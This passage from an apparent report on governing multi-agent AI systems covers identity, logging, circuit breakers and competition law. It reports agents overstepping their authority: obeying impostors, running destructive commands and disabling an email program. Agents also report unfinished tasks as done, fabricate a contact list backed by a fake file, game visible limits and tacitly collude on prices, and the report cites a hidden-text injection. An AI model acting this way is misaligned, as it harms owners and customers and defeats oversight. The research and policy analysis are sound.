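Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need to raise 10. The two richer agents have enough between them, but they can instead contribute nothing in the first round and let the third be eliminated. One agent wrote that contributing nothing would ensure that another "remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated".

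Chen then tested whether the payoffs or the wording caused this behaviour. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the rule removed a poorest agent 81 per cent of the time when the instructions said that it would. When Chen deleted that sentence but kept the rule, the figure fell to 22 per cent, and first-round payments rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the target. Most of this reduction in removals disappeared in three-round games, where the figure was 65 per cent, because agents worked out the hidden rule after seeing whom it removed.

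These games are far simpler than a real workplace or market. The agents can't talk to one another, and several of the models are old. The testing method should apply to real settings better than the specific results do. Chen proposes that operators test a rule with the models and conditions they will use, approve it only if the harm stays within a stated limit, and test again whenever the model, the instructions or the rule changes.

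### Mistaken detectors, adaptable agents and unsupervised enforcers

A detector can get worse without anyone noticing. In another part of their study, Marsden and colleagues had saboteurs weaken the supports of a mine at night, and a tribunal of simple software agents had to decide why the mine collapsed. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. The researchers then made the tribunal keep any earlier reading that a new alarm replaced, so that a sudden change would prompt a closer inspection. Wrongful blame fell to 4 cases, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

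When Marsden and colleagues gradually removed those earlier readings again, wrongful blame rose about tenfold, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, was just as decisive, and even improved on one of its routine health checks. An operator who tracked only the number of verdicts would have missed the problem. Planted test cases, like those described earlier for checking classifiers, would have exposed it.

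Agents also adapt to whatever a rule measures. Abdullah X had four agents request shares of a common computing supply, with a limit of 30 units each. Some agents were told to maximise the group's welfare and needed fewer than 30 units. Of these, 2 of 256 requested exactly 30 when they couldn't see the limit, and 16 of 256 did when they could. When they were also told to request only what the task needed, none requested exactly 30. The effect is small, but these agents had no reason to game the limit. An agent that did have a reason could use a public rule file to stay just below every threshold.

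Operators can respond by revising the rules, but agents may not be good at doing this for themselves. In fishing simulations from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated their own enforceable contracts and often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was provably wasteful. The market experiment did not test revision during operation, because the researchers tuned the fines in trial runs and then locked them.

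The enforcer also needs oversight. A governance graph helps by limiting its discretion. The Oracle can't fine anyone, and in the market experiment the software denied 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. But whoever writes the file controls both programs and may have interests of their own. In the duopoly, for example, collusion raises the firms' total sales revenue from 2,400 to 2,475, so a marketplace that charges a percentage of sales would earn slightly more by ignoring the collusion. Legal penalties on the marketplace could correct that incentive.

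On the open internet, there may be no one to enforce rules on agents. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the network of services around OpenClaw agents against 64 functions that a society's institutions might perform, such as settling disputes and punishing offenders. At most 19 per cent had any publicly documented basis, and nothing coordinated them. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of society, and a different theory would give a different percentage. Ruan also warns that some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, so sanctions have to work on agents that never accepted the rules.

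### Incentives or dispositions

Researchers disagree about whether good rules are enough or whether the agents must also be inclined to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for incentives in *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting instead of cooperating. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7. The researchers then added mechanisms that make it in each player's interest to cooperate.

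| Mechanism | Average result | After users switch to the most successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Players see a partner's past behaviour towards others | 23–32 | Not tested |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59 | 99 |
| Players can let a mediator act for them | 70 | 100 |
| Players can agree on binding payments | 80 | 100 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. This selection drives out the cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but favours cooperation when there is repeated play, a mediator or binding payments.

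Huang and colleagues reply that no contract covers everything. Suppose two agents write software together, and a contract can check that each delivers its code but not how carefully it worked. Careful work costs an agent 3 and adds 4 to the project's value, which the two share equally. A selfish agent would give up 3 to gain 2, so neither works carefully, although both would be better off by 1 if they did. An agent that also values the total welfare W may choose differently. Huang and colleagues write its goal as

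V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. Careful work lowers u by 1 and raises W by 1, so the agent works carefully if λ is above 1.

They prove that when a contract can't distinguish situations that call for different actions, selfish agents can't achieve the full possible benefit under any available contract. The proof assumes that in some of those situations no available contract makes the best outcome a stable choice for selfish agents, so it can't show how common such situations are.

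Their experiments give a better idea of the size of the shortfall. In two games with hidden effort and automatically enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish fell 60 and 68 points short of the best possible result on a 100-point scale. Without hidden effort, they fell 16 points short. Agents told to maximise the group's total came within about 2 points even with hidden effort. In the fishing simulations, the selfish agents still tried to exceed the enforced catch limit in 28 per cent of rounds.

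That gap depends heavily on the instruction to be selfish. With no instruction either way, the same models scored 87 and 82 points under enforced contracts, but only 9 and 28 without a contract. The headline figures therefore greatly overstate the loss for ordinary agents with a good contract.

Theory also supports working on agents' dispositions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that even extremely capable agents may fail to cooperate because the usual way of building them treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, while deployed agents change that world. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that training or prompting agents to be cooperative helps only when developers and users choose to do it.

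GPT-4o was the only one of Huang and colleagues' five models that clearly gave weight to others' welfare without being told to. It was also the most cooperative model in Tewolde and colleagues' games when there was no mechanism, but it earned the least and selection eliminated it. Cooperative agents can handle situations that a contract doesn't cover, but they need rules that stop selfish agents from exploiting them. Huang and colleagues accept this, noting that a single selfish agent can make a cooperative group collapse. They suggest that agents prove their cooperativeness to one another before they start work, for example by letting others inspect their code. This would require a reliable way for agents to identify each other.

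## Identity, records and emergency stops

A marketplace can fine an agent's owner only if it knows who the owner is. Most other rules also need shared systems that identify which agent acted and for whom, record what it did, and stop agents when something goes wrong. An ordinary order between two firms shows what these systems have to do. Suppose a café chain's agent tries to buy 20,000 paper cups at 5 cents each, or $1,000 in total, from the agent of a supplier the chain has never used. A week later, 200,000 cups arrive with a bill for $10,000.

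### What an agent ID has to prove

Before accepting the order, the supplier's agent needs to verify that a real customer is behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an agent its own ID, made up of a unique identifier and attributes such as test results or past incidents.

An ID is useless if anyone can copy or invent one. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the supplier, forge one in the café chain's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. Only the issuer has the secret key that produces its signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To stop another agent from using a genuine ID, the system also has to tie the ID to each message, for instance by having the agent sign its messages with its own key.

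These checks show who issued an ID but not whether its contents are true. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the café's case, different parties would have to vouch for different claims.

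| Claim about the café's agent | Who could vouch for it | When the claim should lapse |
|---|---|---|
| It runs a particular model and code | The company that runs it | The model or code changes |
| The café chain answers for its actions | A bank or company registry | The chain withdraws its backing |
| It may spend up to $15,000 on supplies | The café chain | The month ends |
| It passed a security test | An independent auditor | The auditor learns of a new weakness |

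An issuer also needs a way to cancel an ID. If IDs expire after an hour, a hijacked agent can use its ID for at most an hour after the issuer stops renewing it. The supplier can instead check a list of cancelled IDs before each important step, which works immediately but only while the list is available. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) combines short-lived IDs with a fresh check at every critical operation. Its IDs are tied to signatures of the agent's current code and model, so they would expose an altered program but not an agent that had read a malicious message, because the message changes neither.

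### Passing authority down the chain

Some firms let an agent log in as an employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online logins, compares this to giving another person your password. Nobody can then tell from the firm's logs whether the agent or the employee was responsible for an unauthorised act.

A safer method is to give the agent a token, a digital pass with limited permissions. Suppose the café chain's purchasing manager issues one that lets the agent spend up to $15,000 a month on supplies. The agent starts a sub-agent to collect quotes and gives it a narrower token that doesn't let it place orders. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that each sub-agent have its own ID with a verifiable link to its parent. The supplier could then trace any request back to the manager, and the manager could cancel the agent's authority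 along with everything that depends on it.

Narrow permissions for each agent don't limit what a group can do. If an agent with a $15,000 allowance starts ten sub-agents and passes the full allowance to each, they can spend $150,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the token system has to deduct all their spending from one shared budget. Chan and colleagues point out that users can also break the link between parent and child agents by copying text from one agent into a new one.

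A valid token shows that the agent was allowed to order, but not that anyone wanted what it ordered. The bill for 200,000 cups is well within the $15,000 limit. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list related open questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include how an agent can convey the intent of an action, and how to give it the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

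### When agents can't tell who is in charge

Agents also have to check the authority of whoever gives them instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents cannot do this reliably. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents by chat and email, often trying to trick or break them.

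The paper describes eleven representative cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that wasted resources. They were vulnerable to people posing as their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In a conflict over a confidential email, one agent had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its entire email program and did not properly check whether the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when it was not.

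Signed instructions would have helped with the impostors, because an agent could have checked a signature instead of trusting a displayed name. They would not have prevented the false reports or a careless response to a genuine owner. Shapira and colleagues describe five further cases in which attacks mostly failed, including one where an agent refused to help forge emails. The study shows that these agent failures can happen with real tools, but it was not designed to measure how often they do.

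### Finding the owner and settling the dispute

The café chain refuses to pay for the extra 180,000 cups. To pursue the claim, the supplier must be able to find the firm behind the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A registry could link the two and record who is responsible for each agent. Without one, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains, someone harmed by an agent sees the interaction but has no direct way to identify the operator. Hundreds of victims of one romance-scam agent, for example, might each know only its invented persona.

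The two firms' records may also disagree. For example, the café's log might show an order for 20,000 cups while the supplier's shows 200,000. If each new entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, as described for governance graphs, an altered entry will no longer match the fingerprint stored after it. But a firm that controls its whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint so that they all match again.

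The agents can prevent this by signing each message together with a fingerprint of the conversation so far, and keeping each other's signed messages. Neither firm can then convincingly alter the record without the other's secret key. The firms could also send their latest fingerprint to a third party, which would not need to see the conversation. A firm could still delete its own records, but the other firm would have a copy.

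Here, the signed messages show that the café's agent ordered 200,000 cups, but not why. The agent may have made a mistake, or the supplier's website may have contained hidden text telling agents to add a zero. To find out, an investigator would need the agent's transcript and a saved copy of the page. Proof of delivery should come from the carrier's system, since agents can report unfinished work as finished.

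The simplest remedy is to undo the order. Chan and colleagues use the term "rollbacks" for systems that undo agents' actions, and banks already do something similar with fraudulent payments. The café can return unopened boxes but not used cups. Easy reversals also make sales harder for suppliers to predict, and owners may supervise their agents less if somebody else pays for mistakes. Insurance that makes owners pay part of each loss could reduce that problem.

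### Standards in 2026

Some of the technology already exists. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, uses OAuth, an established standard, to grant limited access. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents built by different companies exchange messages. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a post on designing identity systems for agents.

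NIST's main project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, but the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. The project will focus on agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first version would not cover a café and a supplier that have never met.

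Government agencies have a similar gap. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), said they had no unified system for identifying agents. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that industry groups are developing ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. These groups include GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that systems for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour are less mature.

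### Privacy, large platforms and agents without IDs

An ID that follows an agent everywhere can reveal a lot about its user. A personal assistant might book medical appointments, donate to a political party and look for a new job, and anyone who collected records of these activities could combine them. Governments could also demand users' names. Chan and colleagues reply that tying an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This protects users from the other party to a deal, but it makes the intermediary a target for hackers and governments. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials in high-stakes settings, such as large payments, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

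Large platforms could use agent IDs to gain an advantage over rivals. A company that runs both agents and an ID system might refuse to recognise other companies' IDs, or prevent a firm from taking its agent's reputation elsewhere. Open standards and laws that require systems to work together would help, but a standard can also become hard to replace. For example, the system that directs traffic between internet networks does not verify the routes that networks announce, so in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A more secure version of the system has spread slowly, partly because each network gains little until many others switch.

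The agents most likely to cause harm may never register, and people can run their own agents without going through a company that issues IDs. Services can respond by refusing high-risk requests from agents without an ID, or by limiting how many requests those agents can make. A telephone company, for example, could require an ID before letting an agent call strangers. This protects the services that ask for IDs, but not the rest of the internet, and a registered user can still lend an ID to someone else. An ID system alone would not have let Hugging Face identify who was attacking it in July, because agents breaking into a computer have no reason to identify themselves.

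### The crash of 6 May 2010

IDs and logs help people after something has gone wrong, while a circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when the problem is still happening. Every circuit breaker needs something to measure, a threshold, an action and a way to restart. Stock exchanges have the most experience with them, much of it gained from the flash crash of 2010.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume,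 so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these fast trading programs accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's own circuit breaker stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although one event can't prove it. Experts still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed to the crash. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, some to as little as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

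A circuit breaker for the whole share market already existed, but the fall of about 9 per cent was too small to trigger it. Regulators then introduced new rules.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-share pause (June 2010) | One share's price | A 10% move within five minutes | Five-minute pause on all US exchanges |
| Price bands (from 2013) | One share's price against its recent average | 5% for most large shares | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
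| Market-wide halt (revised 2013) | The S&P 500 against the previous day's close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15-minute halt for the first two, closure for the day at 20% |

Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the crash, partly because they had to combine records from many sources. The SEC responded by requiring the largest traders to obtain identification numbers and by ordering a single record of orders across US exchanges. That record raised the same privacy concerns as agent IDs. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual investors' names, addresses and birth years.

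### What to measure when there is no price

A share price is easy to monitor because it is a single public number that is updated with every trade. Agents that write software or answer customers produce no comparable number, so an operator would have to combine several weaker signals.

| Possible signal | Problem it might reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts between agents per hour | An unauthorised group forming | A new project |
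| Share of agents taking the same unusual action | A shared mistake | A real emergency |
| Blocked actions per hour | Agents testing their limits | An expired password |
| Sub-agents started per hour | A runaway loop | A busy season |

Suppose an operator's agents normally make an average of 20 new contacts an hour, each independent of the others. If the circuit breaker trips at 35, chance alone will cause about 13 false halts a year. Raising the threshold to 40 reduces that to about one every two years. But if the average doubles to 40 for an hour every Monday morning, a breaker set at 40 will trip on about half of all Mondays. Predictable busy periods can cause far more false halts than chance, so the operator needs to adjust the threshold for them.

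A sudden change like the July message board would trip almost any such rule, but a slower one could pass unnoticed. If contacts grow by 2 per cent a week and the system keeps adjusting its baseline to match, they can nearly triple in a year without setting off an alarm. An operator can guard against this by adding a fixed upper limit, as the market-wide rule does by measuring the fall over a whole day.

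### When a halt does harm

Circuit breakers can make a problem worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds fell far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because traders couldn't price or trade shares that were paused. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share market for the day after a 7 per cent move. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market on two of its first four days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that know the threshold for an emergency stop might likewise rush to finish their tasks before they reach it.

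Stopping agents in the middle of a task can also cause damage. If the café's agent stops after paying but before sending the delivery address, the chain has paid for cups it won't receive. An agent stopped while moving customer records between databases could leave half of them in each. Designers can mark the points where each task is safe to interrupt. The circuit breaker can then block new tasks and let each agent continue to its next safe point before stopping it. This would also give an agent in the middle of an attack extra time, so the circuit breaker needs a deadline after which it stops every agent.

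Stopping activity in one place can also move it elsewhere. The rules introduced after the flash crash paused trading in a share on every US exchange at once, because traders would otherwise have moved to an exchange that was still open. No common authority could do this for agents on the open internet. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services give agents a separate entrance, which a service could close during an emergency while people keep using the normal website. But closing that entrance would achieve less as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

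Restarting agents without fixing the cause may repeat the problem, as happened at OpenAI in early July. A restart rule should therefore require someone to identify the cause before agents restart, rather than relying on a timer.

### Keeping agents' markets separate

Designers could limit in advance how far agents' failures can spread, instead of stopping agents in an emergency. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets where agents trade with one another as "sandbox economies". These can be emergent, arising as people adopt agents, or intentional, meaning designed. They can also be permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. The researchers expect that if nothing changes, the agent economy will be large, emergent and highly permeable. Agents would take part in the human economy, and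 a crash among them could spread to it.

Giving agents their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could make the boundary between the agent economy and the human one less permeable. A collapse in an agent market would then do less damage outside it. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because the agents could not buy anything people want. Changing the boundary also requires many firms to act together, since a firm that keeps its agents in a separate market may lose business to competitors that don't.

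Tomašev and colleagues also consider auctions as a way to divide scarce resources fairly. In one example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and one withdraws in return for payment. Suppose the room is worth 60 credits to the first person and 40 to the second. If the first pays the second 50 credits to withdraw, the first is 10 credits better off than without the room, and the second is 10 credits better off than if they had got it free.

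That exchange is fair only if both people started with similar means. If one has 10,000 credits and the other has 50, the bids mostly reflect wealth. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an imaginary auction in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power and bidding continues until nobody would prefer another person's share. An agent market could come close to this by giving every user the same number of credits. But if users can buy more credits with ordinary money, richer people will regain their advantage, so a fair auction has to make credits hard to buy. Even then, a person with a more capable agent could get more out of the same credits, as happened with the stronger models in Anthropic's marketplace.

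## Law, liability and regulation across organisations

Agent IDs, shared records and emergency stops protect only the organisations that adopt them. A government can make adoption compulsory, and a court can make a firm pay for the harm its agents cause. But most laws depend on identifying a person or company that did something wrong, and a group of agents can cause harm even when no person or company has.

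Suppose firms A, B and C sell the same printer cartridge on an online marketplace, and each has an agent that sets prices to maximise long-run profit. Over two months the agents raise the price from $10 to $12 without exchanging a message, much as pricing agents have done in experiments. No manager asked for the increase or knew about it. Customers still buy 100,000 cartridges a month, so they pay $200,000 a month more in total.

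### Who can act in each setting

Reid and colleagues ask who can act on each kind of failure. The answer depends on whether the agents operate within a single organisation (singular governance), on a shared platform (federated governance) or on the open internet (open environments).

Under *singular governance*, one organisation can set every agent's goals and permissions, read all the records and shut everything down, but things can still go wrong. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

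Labelling each shared file with its creator and supporting evidence would have exposed the empty file. The group already included models from different companies, which did not help. Gaps remain in testing and learning. Risk assessors are used to approving a fixed list of activities, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Firms also rarely publish the failures they find internally.

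Under *federated governance*, the members or a platform can write duties such as joint testing into a contract and build some of them into shared software. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

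The buyer's agent should have checked again just before committing, and the marketplace could have added a cooling-off period. Without one, the buyer can't reverse the deal alone. By law, a firm that privately limits a human agent's authority usually still owes the money if the seller reasonably believed the agent was authorised to make the deal. If courts treat software agents the same way, the buyer will have to pay.

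In *open environments*, an organisation controls only its own agent. It can restrict what the agent does, or have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Fabricated identities can undermine the second option. One agent can register four identities and have three of them recommend the fourth, so a cautious customer's agent sees what look like three satisfied clients. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each.

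Tying each identity to a verified owner would let a reputation system count those three recommendations as one. But no one has the authority to issue such identities to everyone. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, solved a similar problem for encrypted websites by giving away certificates, but agents have no equivalent. No single operator can stop a failure everywhere either, and an operator that triggered a wider halt might face claims from the businesses it interrupted.

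The three cartridge sellers belong to the federated tier. Their marketplace can ban collusion in its terms, look for matching price rises and suspend the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most failures, benefits the firms that run the agents. Sellers therefore have little reason to look for it, and buyers may need help from outside the marketplace.

### Why competition law struggles without an agreement

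In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A seller that sees a rival's public price and decides on its own to match it does not break this rule, even if every seller does the same. A practical reason for this is that a judge can order firms to stop talking to one another but could hardly order them to ignore their rivals' public prices.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court ruled against the agency in a case about four petrol-additive makers with similar pricing practices, because it had shown neither collusion nor other oppressive conduct.

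Software has not changed the law in cases where competitors first agree to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors and using software to carry out the agreement. Cases in which competitors merely use the same software are harder. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 because the company's software used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. But in August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software.

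The cartridge sellers' conduct is even less like an agreement, since they share neither private data nor a supplier. Their agents' written reasoning might not help the buyers much. Suppose A's agent wrote, "The others will probably match a higher price, so I will raise mine." A human manager could lawfully reason and act the same way. The marketplace could still suspend the agent for this, because its terms can prohibit lawful conduct.

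EU law reaches somewhat further by covering "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's highest court held that a national court could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not object. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm can't avoid liability by blaming its pricing algorithm. But EU law lets firms adapt independently to what competitors visibly do. The Commission could instead argue that the three sellers jointly dominate the market and charge excessive prices, but this is difficult to prove.

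US states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. The law makes lawsuits easier to start, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or one firm coercing another into adopting a price. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November that a federal court had blocked part of that law. According to The Business Index's newsletter *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026), a ban in Maryland was in force by October and 24 states were considering more laws on algorithmic pricing.

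Some laws on algorithmic pricing don't address collusion. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council voted to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. The cartridge sellers would comply, because they charge everyone $12. A separate city proposal, the Power Act, could matter more to their buyers because it would let private parties sue over unfair practices, including some involving pricing software. Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* calls its prospects uncertain.

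### AI laws and trading rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply or use AI systems or models. Its strictest rules for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, which include setting individuals' premiums for life and health insurance but not pricing printer cartridges. Extra duties for the most powerful models depend partly on the amount of computing used in training, which does not measure how many agents later interact. All three sellers could therefore comply with the Act while their agents kept the price at $12.

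Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, deals with agents directly but is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make named people accountable, use technical controls and inform users of their responsibilities. Each cartridge seller could follow this advice and have a manager who is accountable for its agent, but none of those managers would be accountable for the combined price.

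Ruan considers both frameworks broadly adequate for systems inside one organisation. Problems arise when agents with different owners meet on the internet, because some provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. Ruan argues that even if everyone followed these two frameworks and three others, nothing would connect the separate duties into a working system.

Rules for automated trading come closer to governing a group, because they bind both the traders and the exchanges they use. EU firms that trade by algorithm must notify regulators, test their software, limit its orders and be able to cancel all of them at once. Exchanges there must be able to halt trading. In the United States, a 2010 rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market.

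The Securities and Exchange Commission enforced that rule against the broker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the firm sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to show that anyone had meant to disrupt the market.

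A similar rule for shopping agents could require sellers to test their agents against one another and watch for rising margins. But trading rules work because every order must go through a licensed broker and an exchange, and agents on the open internet use neither. Trading rules also mainly prevent errors and sudden disorder, so software that slowly raised a price to $12 and kept it there would pass most of the checks.

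### Who pays for the cartridges

The table applies each approach to firms A, B and C, assuming that their agents saw only public prices. The last two approaches are possible rules that no legislature has adopted for this situation.

| Approach | What someone must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on agreements | The firms agreed | No liability |
| EU ban on concerted practices | The firms knowingly cooperated | Probably no liability |
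| California's 2026 law | A conspiracy or coercion involving a common algorithm | No liability, though a shared supplier would make a lawsuit easier to start |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties for a system or model | No liability for the price |
| Marketplace terms | A breach of contract | Suspension, but not necessarily refunds |
| Duties modelled on trading rules | A firm lacked proper tests or monitoring | Liability for careless firms |
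| Strict liability for principals | The agents caused harm | All three pay |

Strict liability means that a principal pays for harm its agent causes even if the principal was careful. Baronchelli finds an old justification for it in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), the principle that someone who acts with another person's authority binds that person. An AI agent's owner benefits from the agent's bargains and is usually better placed than a stranger to control it.

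The rule suits a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where one company ran all the agents and the victim was easy to identify. It is harder to apply to prices. If the firms' costs rose by $1.50 a cartridge during those two months, the competitive price might now be $11.50. The overcharge would then be $50,000 a month instead of $200,000, and a court would have to choose between the estimates. It would also have to divide the amount owed among three firms, none of which could have kept the price high alone.

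A more basic objection is that a manager who raised the price to $12 by hand, after watching the same rivals, would owe nothing. A legislature could justify treating agents differently by arguing that they react faster and reach high prices more reliably, but the evidence for that comes mostly from simulations. A firm could also avoid the rule by having a person approve each price the agent suggests.

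Parties other than the principal may also be responsible for an agent's behaviour. *Governance & Regulation* summarises the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that agents may serve their developers' goals instead of their users'. If a developer trained all three agents to avoid price wars, making only the sellers pay would not remove the cause.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions proposals to encourage openness by reducing liability for organisations that log and disclose what their agents do. It also notes that courts struggle to decide what was foreseeable when an opaque agent acts against its designer's intent. Under a disclosure rule, an organisation could hand over its records and pay less, which would help investigators but leave buyers to recover the rest of their losses elsewhere.

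The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require proof of carelessness. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate someone whose only loss was paying too much. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Proposals for rules that cover groups

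In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo on governing multi-agent systems, based on a workshop it held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises the memo's five areas for action, which the table applies to the cartridge sellers.

| Action | What the memo proposes | What it could do about the cartridges |
|---|---|---|
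| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | Show which firm and model are behind each price |
| Evaluate | Tests of agents interacting with other systems | Reveal before launch that the three agents raise prices together |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Detect the matching rises and suspend the agents |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Warn other marketplaces that use the same agents |
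| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | Make the high price less profitable |

The first four would produce better evidence, but only the fifth would change what the firms gain. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether matching prices without an agreement should be illegal. The memo also doesn't settle which actors should carry out each task. Eight days later, the foundation held a seminar on that question, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

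#### When a group needs scrutiny

No regulator could examine every pair of agents that share a calendar, so rules of this kind need a threshold. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes outlawing large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten agents to 719,400 for the 1,200 agents on the July message board.

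However, size alone would be a poor test. It would allow the three cartridge agents but block the roughly 10,000 agents that, Davenport notes, OpenAI had recently set to work on a mathematical problem. An owner could also get around it by splitting 90 agents into ten groups of nine that read the same folder.

A more useful threshold would be based on what the agents can affect. A regulator might require a joint test when agents set the prices for more than, say, 30 per cent of a product's sales, or when they can start copies of themselves and access external systems. The first condition would cover the cartridge sellers, and the second would cover the July swarm. Any such number would be a guess at first, and regulators would need incident records to improve it.

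#### Reporting incidents

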